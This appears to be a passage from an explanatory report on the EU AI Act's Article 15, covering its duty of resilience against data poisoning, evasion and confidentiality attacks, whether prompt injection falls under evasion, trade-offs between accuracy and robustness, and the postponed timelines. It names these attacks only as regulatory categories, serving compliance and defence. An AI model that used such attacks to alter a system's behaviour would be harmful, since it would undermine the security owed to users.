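*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how a system behaves. This duty has no exception for unlikely attacks, but the article also requires security measures to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which lets a provider take likelihood into account. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, similarly argues that both precaution and proportionality shape the Act's controls.

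The article lists data poisoning, poisoning of pre-trained components, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Providers must, where appropriate, have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. The article does not mention prompt injection, but it describes evasion as inputs designed to make a model err, which is probably broad enough to include prompt injection.

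High-risk systems must also have an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. A provider that chooses a robust model may therefore have to declare a lower accuracy. The article does not specify how much accuracy a provider may give up for security, which is the question Raff and colleagues try to answer with their formula.

The mailbox assistant is probably not high-risk. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists customer-service chatbots and spam filters among the applications that face few or no rules. A similar assistant that sorted job applications would probably be high-risk.

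The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the standards for high-risk systems was ready, and it covers quality management. Until the others appear, providers have to decide for themselves which defences are appropriate. A provider that leaves out an expensive defence because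 an attack is unlikely should therefore record its likelihood estimate, the evidence behind it and the likelihood at which it would add the defence.
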